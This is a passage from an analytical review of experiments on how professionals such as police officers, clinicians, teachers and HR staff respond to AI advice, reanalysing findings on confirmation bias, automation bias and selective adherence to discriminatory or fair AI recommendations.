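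The same analysis implies that officers followed the AI in about 58% of all vignettes, or roughly 170 of 294. Only 132 vignettes contained congruent advice, so officers must have followed incongruent advice at least about 38 times, nearly a quarter of the times they received it. The AI may have changed their minds, or they may have preferred the recommended location from the start. Another group of officers chose between the locations without advice, which could have helped to settle this, but the researchers left that group out because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

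### When reviewers give their own answer first

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) asked mental-health professionals, and psychology students who knew how triage works (sorting patients by the kind of care they need and how soon they need it), to make a preliminary diagnosis from a vignette. Participants then saw information and a recommendation from a mock AI system. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more inclined to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis.

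This is better evidence that a reviewer's own belief matters, because the advice matched or contradicted each participant's own decision. It covers acceptance as well as trust. However, it applies most directly to judgement-first review, because participants had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the advice.

Participants who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that departed from their judgement. They had good reason to be if they were more accurate than the AI, but claiming expertise doesn't show that they were. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advisers, cites earlier work in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI.

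People who are confident in an answer may keep it whether or not it is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which 27 participants initially disagreed with an AI. Those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75), even after the analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were correct. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers chose this analysis after the experiment.

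Resistance to contradictory AI advice may have nothing to do with AI. A psychologist might be just as reluctant to accept a different diagnosis from a colleague. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) describes an experiment that can separate resistance to AI from resistance to contradiction in general. In it, 372 Danish primary care physicians diagnosed and treated invented patients with a possible urinary tract infection, before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. Some physicians learned that the signal was an AI prediction, and others that it was the result of a dipstick, a familiar urine test with the same accuracy. If physicians discount a contradictory AI prediction more than a contradictory dipstick result, their beliefs about AI are part of the reason.

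### What teachers know about their students

Nazaretsky, Cukurova and colleagues (2021), in *Confirmation bias and trust*, collected the opinions of science teachers who had tried several AI tools for schools. The teachers were similarly reluctant to accept recommendations that contradicted what they already knew about their students. This was not a vignette experiment, and the researchers did not randomly vary whether the advice fitted the teachers' views, but the study does show that the pattern can appear when professionals think about real people.

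The teachers' reluctance may have been reasonable. A teacher who has watched a student work for months has evidence that software may lack, such as how the student reacts to a hard question or what is happening at home. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), an interview study across several professions, found that people often put their own expertise first, partly because experience gives them context that models miss. One interviewee said that personal stories and past experience usually sway people more. Confidence in personal knowledge can therefore rest on important facts or on a few memorable cases.

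Nazaretsky, Cukurova and colleagues found that teachers expected AI to be absolutely correct even in tasks with no absolutely correct answer, such as grading open-ended questions. If a teacher would give an essay 7 out of 10 and the software gives it 8, both marks may be defensible. A teacher who treats the difference as a software error will lose trust in the software for no good reason.

Training may change such expectations. *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology and a professional development program* (Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues, 2022), a later study of an AI grading tool, reported that explaining how the AI makes decisions and how it can complement teachers can reduce their concerns and increase their trust. *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance* (Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues, 2025) found that understanding, trust and acceptance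 rose together among 41 chemistry teachers. But more acceptance is an improvement only if the recommendations are good.

### How confirmation and contradiction change confidence

In *What's the Difference?* (2026), Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues gave 81 lay people eight descriptions each of an invented patient's symptoms. Participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard an AI recommendation, which confirmed their choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four, and gave a final diagnosis and confidence rating. The researchers had scripted every recommendation. Although the experiment concerned self-diagnosis, participants did not judge their own symptoms.

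| | AI confirmed the diagnosis | AI contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants changed their diagnosis | 1.2% of trials | 45.7% of trials |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 points | −0.09 points |
| Average time to final decision | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The main aim was to see whether the AI's voice mattered. Half the recommendations came in a human-like voice with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, machine-like one. Participants clearly noticed the difference, but the researchers found no effect on diagnoses, confidence or decision time.

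The participants gave up their own diagnosis in almost half the cases where the AI contradicted it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that automation bias alone could explain these changes. But they see confirmation bias in the confidence ratings, because people who weigh evidence evenly should lose about as much confidence when the AI contradicts them as they gain when it agrees.

That argument does not hold if some participants switch diagnoses. In the 176 trials where participants kept their diagnosis despite the contradiction, their confidence fell by 0.36 points. In the 148 where they switched, they were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. The average change of −0.09 therefore combines lower confidence in a kept diagnosis with slightly higher confidence in a new one.

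Perfectly rational people could produce the same pattern. Suppose every participant is 60% sure of their first diagnosis, and half believe the AI is right 80% of the time while the other half believe it is right 50% of the time. If they all assume that the AI's errors are independent of their own and that each wrong diagnosis is equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the following results.

| Participant's belief about the AI | After confirmation | After contradiction |
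|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 92% sure | Switches, and is 67% sure of the new diagnosis |
| Right 50% of the time | 75% sure | Keeps the first diagnosis, and is 50% sure |

On average, confirmation raises these imaginary participants' confidence by about 24 percentage points, and contradiction lowers it by about 2. The researchers also found a gap in the trials where people kept their first diagnosis, but the imaginary participants would show one there too. The real participants may still have been biased. To find out, researchers would have to ask them how accurate they thought the AI was.

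The decision times are also ambiguous. Participants may have stopped thinking once the AI agreed with them, which is how confirmation bias would lead a reviewer to miss a mistake that they and the AI both made. But even without confirmation bias, choosing between two competing diagnoses takes longer than repeating an answer.

Professionals may also be harder to sway. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), describes a study in which explanations from a language model raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. The 46% revision rate among lay people is therefore a poor guide to how often doctors would change their diagnoses.

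### Can reviewers correct faulty systems, and can fair systems correct reviewers?

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers who weigh advice against their own knowledge can correct a faulty system. But they warn that the officers' preference for congruent advice may also lead them to reject a fair system's advice when it contradicts their biases. Bashkirova and Krpan also think practitioners could correct faulty advice, and they call for more research on whether debiased AI can counteract practitioners' biases.

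In the extreme case, a reviewer accepts all advice that matches their own answer and rejects the rest. Their final answer is always their first answer, so the AI has no effect on their accuracy. With this habit, the 80%-accurate reviewer from the earlier example would reject 8 wrong answers and 18 right ones per 100 cases from a 90%-accurate AI, and 24 wrong and 14 right from a 70%-accurate AI. The same habit can therefore lead reviewers to reject both bad and good advice, as Selten and colleagues argue.

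This reviewer has no special ability to recognise bad advice and catches errors only when their own first answer is good. There is some evidence that professionals behave similarly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was correct. Such a reviewer also misses errors they share with the AI. Selten and colleagues warn that officers will not correct an AI whose mistakes match their own biases.

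The claim about fair systems goes further beyond the evidence. The officers chose between escape routes, none of which was fairer than another. Selten and colleagues describe the advice of a fair system as "by design incongruent" with professional judgement, but a fair system would contradict officers only where their judgement was biased or otherwise mistaken. Experiments with advice that matches or contradicts stereotypes test the claim more directly. The police data suggest that officers would trust a fair system somewhat less when it contradicted them, but do not show that it would fail to persuade them, especially since they followed at least some of the incongruent advice.

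### What vignettes leave out

Because every participant sees the same case, a vignette experiment can show that the fit between advice and judgement affects how professionals respond. It can also test advice that would be too dangerous to give in a real case. But participants may respond differently at work, and trust ratings do not reliably predict what they would do. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites research in which people relied more on an AI in complex and uncertain situations, although their trust in it had not changed.

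Real decisions also have consequences that an online survey lacks, such as a robber escaping because an officer picked the wrong location, or a supervisor asking why the officer ignored the AI. The officers found the scenarios fairly easy to relate to (5.24 out of 7), but Selten and colleagues note that officers in the field often work in small teams or under pressure to decide quickly. Fear of blame might make an officer check the AI's advice more carefully, or follow it because the decision will then be easier to defend. Employers can also limit officers' freedom to disagree. Selten and colleagues cite research on similar predictive policing systems, which found that Dutch officers treated the software as a "helping hand", while German officers could not depart from its recommendations as easily.

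The participants may also be unusual. Of about 400 officers invited to the Dutch experiment, 124 completed at least one vignette. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a later test of explanations in predictive policing, recruited 12 retired Dutch officers, partly because serving officers hesitated to join while the EU's AI Act was under discussion. Officers who avoid such studies may have stronger views about AI than those who volunteer.

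Three vignettes are also too few to show what happens as reviewers get used to a system. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable automation. Their officers had no such experience with the mock AI, so the experiment can't rule out automation bias developing later. Reliance can also decline. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research on felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used risk scores less over time.

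It is not always clear why acceptance declines. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts received repeated advice from an AI and became less willing to accept it as the experiment went on. The number of times the AI had disagreed with them did not predict how much they accepted later. If they had simply been learning from each disagreement that the AI was unreliable, those who had seen more disagreements should have become more sceptical.

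Vignettes often have no correct answer. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, who are not medical professionals, did not have their cases clinically validated and did not score any diagnosis as correct. The Dutch police scenarios had no real offender who took one route or the other, so nobody can say whether an officer who ignored the AI made a mistake.

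## Diagnostic experiments: what happens when clinician and AI are both wrong

In diagnostic experiments, unlike in the police scenarios, researchers can know the correct answer from laboratory examination of tissue or from a trial's follow-up of the patient. If they also record the clinician's answer before showing the AI's advice, they can score each change of mind as a gain or a loss. They can also identify cases where the clinician and the AI made the same mistake, which can't be found from ratings of trust.

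### Recurrent ear infections

In one experiment in the thesis, Rosenbacke asked 11 physicians from three Swedish hospitals to judge which of ten young children would have recurrent ear infections. The children had taken part in an earlier vaccination trial, so the outcomes were known. The physicians ranked seven risk factors, such as earlier infections and heredity, and then answered yes or no for each child. Next they saw an AI's prediction, and after that the weight the AI gave each risk factor. They could revise their answers both times and explained their reasoning aloud.

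Rosenbacke designed the AI to be wrong about four of the ten children, but told the physicians to assume that the algorithm had passed validation and met national guidelines.

The physicians made 110 judgements at each stage. In 24 of them, the physician's first answer and the AI's prediction were both wrong, and the physicians kept all 24 wrong answers after seeing the prediction. They also kept 22 of the 31 wrong answers that the AI correctly contradicted (71%), and gave up 6 of the 20 right answers that it wrongly contradicted (30%). Overall accuracy rose only from 50% to 53%.

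The explanations raised it to 57%. With them, physicians corrected nine more errors but also abandoned four more right answers. Only one physician ever changed an answer that the AI agreed with, and did so twice after reading the explanations, once for the better and once for the worse.

Rosenbacke reports that false confirmation made up two thirds of all errors. The figure appears to come from the final stage, when 47 errors remained. In 29 of these (62%), the physician had kept a wrong answer that matched the AI's. But in six of those 29, the physician had started with the right answer and changed it on the AI's advice one stage earlier. If false confirmation means that the physician's own first answer was wrong, it accounts for 23 of the 47 errors, or about half.

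Even that share is weak evidence about other settings. Two of the ten children account for 16 of the 24 shared errors, and the AI was wrong 40% of the time, which gave physicians many chances to share its mistakes.

### Barrett's oesophagus

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) used a more accurate AI and more cases. Twenty-two endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and judged whether each video showed cancer or its precursors. They did this with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas using a heat map. Pathologists had already established the correct answers from tissue samples.

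The published tables sort 1,034 decisions by whether the examiner was right without the AI, whether the AI was right, and whether the examiner was right with its help. The examiners were right in 710 cases (69%) without the AI and 770 (74%) with it. The AI alone was right in 880 (85%).

That leaves 264 errors made with the AI's help. In 154 of them, the examiner was wrong without the AI and stayed wrong although the AI was right. In 79, both were wrong and the examiner's answer didn't change. In 20, the examiner switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and in the last 11 the examiner abandoned a right answer that the AI supported. The table compares these errors with those in the melanoma study and those in Rosenbacke's study, which were counted just after the physicians saw the AI's prediction.

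| Type of final error | Barrett's oesophagus | Melanoma | Ear infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 154 (58%) | 160 (39%) | 22 (42%) |
| False confirmation | 79 (30%) | 131 (32%) | 24 (46%) |
| Accepted wrong advice | 20 (8%) | 64 (15%) | 6 (12%) |
| Left a right answer that the AI supported | 11 (4%) | 58 (14%) | 0 |
| All errors | 264 | 413 | 52 |

False confirmation accounted for many of the errors in all three studies, but rejecting correct advice accounted for more in the two where the AI was usually right. The AI introduced the errors in which clinicians accepted wrong advice, whereas it only failed to prevent the false confirmations. In the Barrett's study, examiners using the AI corrected 91 of their earlier errors and made 31 new ones.

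Roser and colleagues report that examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions in 16% of cases. That is 165 of all 1,034 decisions, most of which contained no error for the AI to correct. In 240 cases, the examiner was wrong without the AI and the AI was right. The examiner stayed wrong in 154 of these (64%), so examiners rejected useful advice much more often than the 16% figure suggests.

The paper also estimates that blind trust in the AI would have produced correct answers in about 16% more cases. But examiners who always followed the AI would have been wrong in the 55 cases where they ended up right and it was wrong, so the net gain would have been 110 cases, or 11%.

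### Experts and non-experts

According to the abstract of the Barrett's study, examiners changed 9% of initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, another figure that the tables don't support. In the tables, the 9% is 11 of the 122 changes examiners made. Of the 710 diagnoses that were right without the AI, 31 (4%) became wrong.

The comparison between experts and non-experts is also based on those 11 changes. When the AI was right and an examiner's answer changed, the change was for the worse in 5 of 21 cases among experts and 6 of 76 among non-experts. Roser and colleagues report that experts were more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one and that non-experts were more likely to correct a wrong one, both with p = 0.042. These seem to be the same result stated in two ways, since a single chi-squared test on the four counts gives that p-value. Fisher's exact test, which suits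 such small numbers better, gives 0.056. The paper also lists four experts, but the number of expert decisions in its tables would fit about six.

A more informative comparison is how each group responded when there was something to correct. When the AI was right and the examiner started out wrong, experts ended up right 28% of the time (16 of 57) and non-experts 38% (70 of 183), a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong and the examiner had been right, experts gave in 28% of the time and non-experts 29%. These results show no sign that expertise protected examiners from bad advice.

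In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether immunotherapy would control patients' lung cancer. Lung-cancer specialists followed incorrect suggestions in 72% of cases and other physicians in 64%.

Experts sometimes resist AI more than less experienced clinicians do. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* covers 1,300 assessments of ear images, and in 499 of them the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of their disagreements with it, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. But when the professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was right only 11 times out of 26.

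Across all groups, the clinicians in that study accepted 79% of conflicting advice, compared with 34% in the Barrett's study and 29% in Rosenbacke's before the explanations. Clinicians' willingness to accept conflicting advice varies, so a rate from one specialty shouldn't be applied to another.

### Tumour-cell estimates and time pressure

Many medical judgements are numbers, and a reviewer can move part of the way towards the AI's number. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) studied 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate.

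The researchers used a real model and did not plant any errors. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial mistakes on others, partly because many of the images came from datasets it had not been trained on. To find shared errors, they later selected the cases in which the final estimate was more than five percentage points from the truth, and the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. This left 216 of the 560 assisted estimates.

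In these cases, the further an expert's first estimate was from the AI's, the further their final estimate was from it too. The coefficient was 0.61, so a first estimate ten points further from the AI's went with a final estimate about six points further from it. Rosbach and colleagues present this as a sign of confirmation bias.

But an expert who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate, however far away it was, would produce the same coefficient. Suppose the expert's first estimate is 60%. The expert would end up about six points from the AI if its estimate is 50%, and about twelve points away if it is 40%, despite giving the AI the same weight both times. The relationship also appears among estimates within five points of the truth, where there was no final error to explain, with a coefficient of 0.52.

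Rosbach and colleagues recognise that the coefficient alone can't establish bias, so they also estimated how much weight the experts gave to each source. They limited this analysis to cases where both the first and final estimates were wrong.

| | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI within 15 points, and wrong in the same direction (78 cases) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
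| AI more than 15 points away (139 cases) | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The paper does not test whether the two AI weights differ. Their published standard errors give the difference of 0.17 a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, assuming the two groups are independent.

The selection of cases also biases the comparison. The AI's estimate was sometimes correct when it was far from the expert's. If the expert adopted it, the final answer was correct and the analysis excluded the case. The analysis therefore omits some of the clearest examples of experts following distant advice. It doesn't lose cases of nearby advice in this way, because if both estimates are well above the truth, any compromise between them is too.

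When the experts' estimates were wrong, they were more confident if the AI's wrong estimate was close to theirs (3.87 on a five-point scale) than if it was far away (3.24). Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which advice close to a person's own numerical estimate raised their confidence even when it barely changed the estimate. That confidence could make pathologists less likely to ask for a recount of samples where they and the AI have made similar errors.

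For half the images, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but they could still answer after the time ran out. The coefficient fell from 0.65 to 0.56 under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues had expected confirmation bias to strengthen, on the theory that people in a hurry fall back on what they already believe. The experts also relied on the AI more, moving an average of 55% of the way towards its estimate, compared with 49% without the countdown (p = 0.005).

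Rosbach and colleagues infer that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, perhaps because automation bias took over. However, the lower coefficient for confirmation bias and the greater reliance on the AI are largely the same result. The coefficient reflects how much of the gap between expert and AI remains, so it has to fall when experts move closer to the AI. The experiment does show that hurried experts relied more on the AI, but it is less clear that this was a bias, since someone who has seen an image for only a few seconds has good reason to trust their own estimate less. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pathologists normally work through a pile of specimens without a countdown for each one.

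*Stuck on Suggestions* describes the same task with the same number of experts and probably draws on the same experiment. It found that experts with more experience and stronger belief in their own ability relied less on the AI.

### Bias or bad luck?

As in the melanoma study, agreement with the AI gave clinicians a good reason to keep their answers, even though some of those answers were wrong. When the endoscopists and the AI agreed, they were right in 640 of 724 cases, or 88%. Even in Rosenbacke's study, where the AI was often wrong, 35 of the 59 answers they agreed on were right.

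Clinicians also can't see which confirmations are false. The endoscopists kept 98% of the right answers that the AI supported and 94% of the wrong ones. In the melanoma study, the figures were 93% and 87%, according to the counts from Wies and colleagues. Both groups kept right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, but any rule for responding to the AI that removed the false confirmations would also have put right answers at risk.

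Rosenbacke's reanalysis of the melanoma data compares how often clinicians changed their answers at different levels of trust in the AI's advice, which they rated from 1 to 10 after each diagnosis. When they rated it below 4, they changed half of the wrong answers that the AI had confirmed, but also 40.5% of the right ones. When they rated it above 8, they changed 2.3% of the wrong answers and 0.6% of the right ones. The full dataset contained 853 correct agreements and 150 wrong ones, so changing answers at the low-trust rates throughout would correct about 75 errors and create about 345. This estimate is rough because the low-trust cases were harder than average, but general suspicion is clearly a poor remedy.

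Many false confirmations probably come from cases that are hard for everyone, as in the melanoma study. In the endoscopy study, the endoscopists and the AI were both wrong 84 times. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened about 48 times. On 10 of the 96 videos, more than half the endoscopists were wrong.

To show that agreement itself does harm, researchers would need a comparison group of clinicians who review the case again without advice. If that group corrected more of their mistakes than the clinicians the AI agreed with, the AI's agreement must have discouraged further thought. None of these experiments included such a group. One of Rosenbacke's physicians did treat the AI's agreement as proof, saying, "I don't change where I'm already correct". That is a sign of confirmation bias, but it is only one remark in a study of 11 people.

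The disagreements are better evidence that clinicians weigh advice badly. The endoscopists were right in only 70 of their 310 disagreements with the AI (23%), yet they kept their own answer in 204 (66%). This could still be sensible if they mainly kept answers they had good reason to trust, but then they should have kept right answers much more often than wrong ones.

| When the AI disagreed | Kept a right answer | Kept a wrong answer |
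|---|---|---|
| Barrett's oesophagus | 71% | 64% |
| Melanoma | 56% | 45% |
| Ear infections, before explanations | 70% | 71% |

The clinicians' willingness to stick to their judgment was at best a weak guide to whether they were right, and two children in Rosenbacke's study suggest why. The AI was right about both, and most physicians were initially wrong about both. All 11 physicians ended up with the right answer for the child they had felt unsure about, but when they felt sure about the other, only one of the nine who were wrong changed their mind. Under the Bayesian benchmark, confident physicians should give advice less weight, but their confidence about the second child was misplaced.

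This looks more like overconfidence than a refusal to consider contrary evidence. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, found that participants gave the AI more weight if they thought it was accurate and less if they were confident in their own assessment. They still put weight on their own assessments even though the AI was often more accurate, and radiologists did the same in an earlier experiment. Some of the endoscopists' resistance could also be caution about an unfamiliar AI, since they generally reported little experience with such systems. Or it could reflect the greater harm of missing a cancer compared with raising a false alarm. The published counts don't separate these two kinds of error.

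These results bear on when a hospital should seek a second human opinion. In a medical ethics debate that Rosenbacke recounts, Kempt and Nagel proposed seeking one only when the physician and the AI disagree. Jongsma and Sand replied that agreement needs checking too. Rosenbacke partly sides with them, recommending that the check depend on the risk to the patient and the accuracy of the AI. In the Barrett's data, a second doctor who reviewed every disagreement would see 310 cases, and the examiner's first answer was wrong in 77% of them. Reviewing every agreement would take 724 second opinions to find 84 errors, or nearly nine per error, provided that the same videos did not mislead the second doctor.

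## Experiments on discrimination: whether review removes or restores it

Organisations often adopt algorithms to keep prejudice out of decisions. An algorithm that never receives an applicant's race cannot respond to it directly, but the person who reviews its output usually knows or can guess the applicant's race. Suppose an algorithm labels 20 of every 100 people in each of two groups as high-risk. If reviewers accept 60% of those labels in one group and 40% in the other, 12 people per 100 in the first group end up with the label and 8 in the second. Such selective adherence could bring back discrimination that the algorithm had avoided. Reviewers could also reject the advice of an algorithm that discriminates, as legislators hope they will when they require human oversight.

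### Risk scores for Black and white defendants

The question goes back to an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in *Disparate Interactions*. They built a risk score like those American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It used age, type of offence and criminal record, but not race, to predict whether the defendant would be rearrested or fail to appear in court.

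The 554 participants were lay people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each read profiles of 25 real defendants, including their race, and estimated the chance of a violation in steps of ten percentage points. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw the algorithm's score. Participants earned more money for more accurate estimates.

To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen compared the two groups' average estimates for the same defendant:

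influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate without the score, t is the average estimate with it, and r is the score. If people estimate a 40% risk without the score and a 50% risk when they see a score of 60%, the score's influence is 0.5.

When the score suggested a higher risk, it influenced participants 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was Black. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk above the score for Black defendants than for white ones. Both figures are relative. For example, if a higher score moved participants' estimates halfway toward it for white defendants, it would move them about 63% of the way for Black defendants.

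Green and Chen assigned the score at random but could not randomise race, because the defendants were real. Black and white defendants may also have differed in their records or alleged offences, and participants may have responded to those differences. The researchers warn against assuming that judges would behave like their participants.

A second study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, added loan applications and tested several ways of presenting the score. Almost every version made people's predictions more accurate, but people showed racial bias in how they used the score under every version and in both settings. An organisation that checks only whether an algorithm improves its staff's accuracy could therefore miss the bias.

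### A low score for a Dutch teacher

In an experiment with invented cases, researchers can change a person's apparent ethnicity and nothing else. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports such an experiment from the Netherlands. Participants imagined sitting on a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

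The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants who dropped her were following the score over the written evaluations. In the first study, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% dropped her when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. About four in five instead dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

The second study had 904 participants. Some saw the lowest-scoring teacher with the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, and the others saw that teacher with a typical Dutch surname. The third study repeated the procedure with 1,345 civil servants in February 2021, soon after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government. The table shows how often participants of Dutch descent followed the low score. The counts are calculated from the published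 percentages.

| Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, both sources | 8.6% (35 of 409) | 12.3% (47 of 383) |
| Study 2, algorithm | 10.6% (23 of 216) | 11.6% (22 of 189) |
| Study 2, human experts | 6.2% (12 of 193) | 12.9% (25 of 194) |
| Study 3, both sources | 8.3% (50 of 603) | 5.0% (30 of 600) |
| Study 3, algorithm | 5.9% (18 of 303) | 2.7% (8 of 292) |
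| Study 3, human experts | 10.7% (32 of 300) | 7.1% (22 of 308) |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude from study 2 that people follow advice selectively when it matches a stereotype. The odds of following the low score were 1.5 times as high for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 2.40). This is significant in a one-sided test (p = .042), which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but not in a two-sided test (p = .083). They had registered their prediction in advance, so a one-sided test was legitimate. But study 3 found a difference in the opposite direction (odds ratio 0.57, two-sided p = .020), which makes it harder to disregard the possibility of an effect in that direction.

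Nearly all of the difference in study 2 came from participants who thought that human experts had produced the score. Among those who saw an algorithm's score, the gap was one percentage point, and the odds ratio calculated from the counts is about 1.1, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.1. The test of whether the ethnic gap depended on the source found no significant difference (p = .147), and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge that it had limited statistical power, so the study doesn't show that people are less selective with algorithms. They think it unlikely that algorithms make the bias much worse, since the estimated gap was smaller with the algorithm.

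The civil servants were less likely to follow the low score for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, whichever source it came from. In studies 2 and 3 combined, participants followed an algorithm's low score for 41 of 519 teachers with a Dutch surname (7.9%) and 30 of 481 with a Moroccan one (6.2%). The two samples differ too much for the combined figures to be good estimates, but these data don't support the claim that people selectively follow algorithms against minorities.

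Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. But the civil servants may have wanted to look unprejudiced, particularly since the survey panel had links to the government, or they may differ from the general public. Nobody can separate these explanations without a similar survey from before the scandal. Overall, the civil servants were also less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow human experts (4.8% against 8.6%). Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, that difference was small and not significant.

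Another problem is that the Moroccan surname always belonged to the teacher with the lowest score, so dropping her and following the advice were the same act. Some participants in study 2 may have wanted to drop a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score. To separate ordinary discrimination from selective adherence, the researchers would have needed to give the name to a high-scoring teacher as well, or to include a group that saw no scores. If participants in that group dropped her just as often, the advice would not explain the choice.

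### Fair and discriminatory AI in hiring and lending

In an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human-resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, compared an AI that discriminated with one designed not to, and included a group that received no advice.

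The applicants were real people from an earlier stage, when 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs after seeing each person's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. HR professionals earned money for the sums that a chosen applicant had solved, and bankers earned it for what a chosen applicant had repaid.

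About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Gaudeul and colleagues predicted that professionals would follow the fair AI more often, but the professionals followed both AIs equally, and neither very much. Even when an AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) accurately reports that overseers were just as likely to follow either AI, but this could suggest that they followed the AIs far more than they did.

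Professionals also rated the two AIs as equally fair, even though they had read how each one worked. Their reported reliance on the AI did not predict how often they followed it, so a company could not have learned much about how often its reviewers followed the AI by asking them.

The professionals had preferences even without an AI. They chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. The published coefficients also imply that German professionals chose an Italian over a comparable German about 44% of the time, while Italian professionals chose the two about equally often. The researchers present the corresponding estimates for the two AIs in charts, which show the following changes.

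| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women favoured, about 54 to 46 | No clear preference | Choices moved towards men, and male professionals came to favour men |
| Nationality | German professionals favoured Germans, and Italian professionals had no clear preference | German professionals still favoured Germans | Choices moved against Italians, especially among Italian professionals |

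The discriminatory AI therefore shifted decisions in the direction of its own bias. Gaudeul and colleagues describe its effect on gender in two ways. In their summary, they report that it introduced a bias against women. In their detailed results, they describe it as reducing gender discrimination, because the professionals had initially favoured women, though this preference reversed among male professionals. An employer that looked only at the overall gap between men and women might have concluded that the discriminatory AI had made its hiring fairer.

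It's also surprising that the fair AI removed the preference for women, since professionals so rarely followed its advice. Professionals with the fair AI also saw a table that listed gender as irrelevant, and read that relying on this AI would ensure that they did not discriminate. These messages might have changed some choices even without any recommendations, though they did not have the same effect on nationality, which the table also listed as irrelevant.

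### Did professionals follow the AI selectively?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that professionals overrode the fair AI in favour of applicants they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. This would be selective adherence, but the results give the conclusion little support.

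Before making any choices, each professional had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured and how much each characteristic mattered. These preferences had about the same effect on their choices with the fair AI, with the discriminatory AI and with no AI. If the professionals had followed advice selectively, the effect should have differed depending on the AI. The researchers also found no sign of a problem they had feared, that professionals would use a fair AI's grades as a baseline and adjust them more precisely towards the people they liked.

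The discriminatory AI moved men's choices towards men more than it moved women's, as selective adherence would predict. Contrary to that prediction, it moved Italian professionals further against Italian applicants than it moved German professionals, who already preferred Germans. Elsewhere in their report, Gaudeul and colleagues state the opposite, that the AI influenced Germans more.

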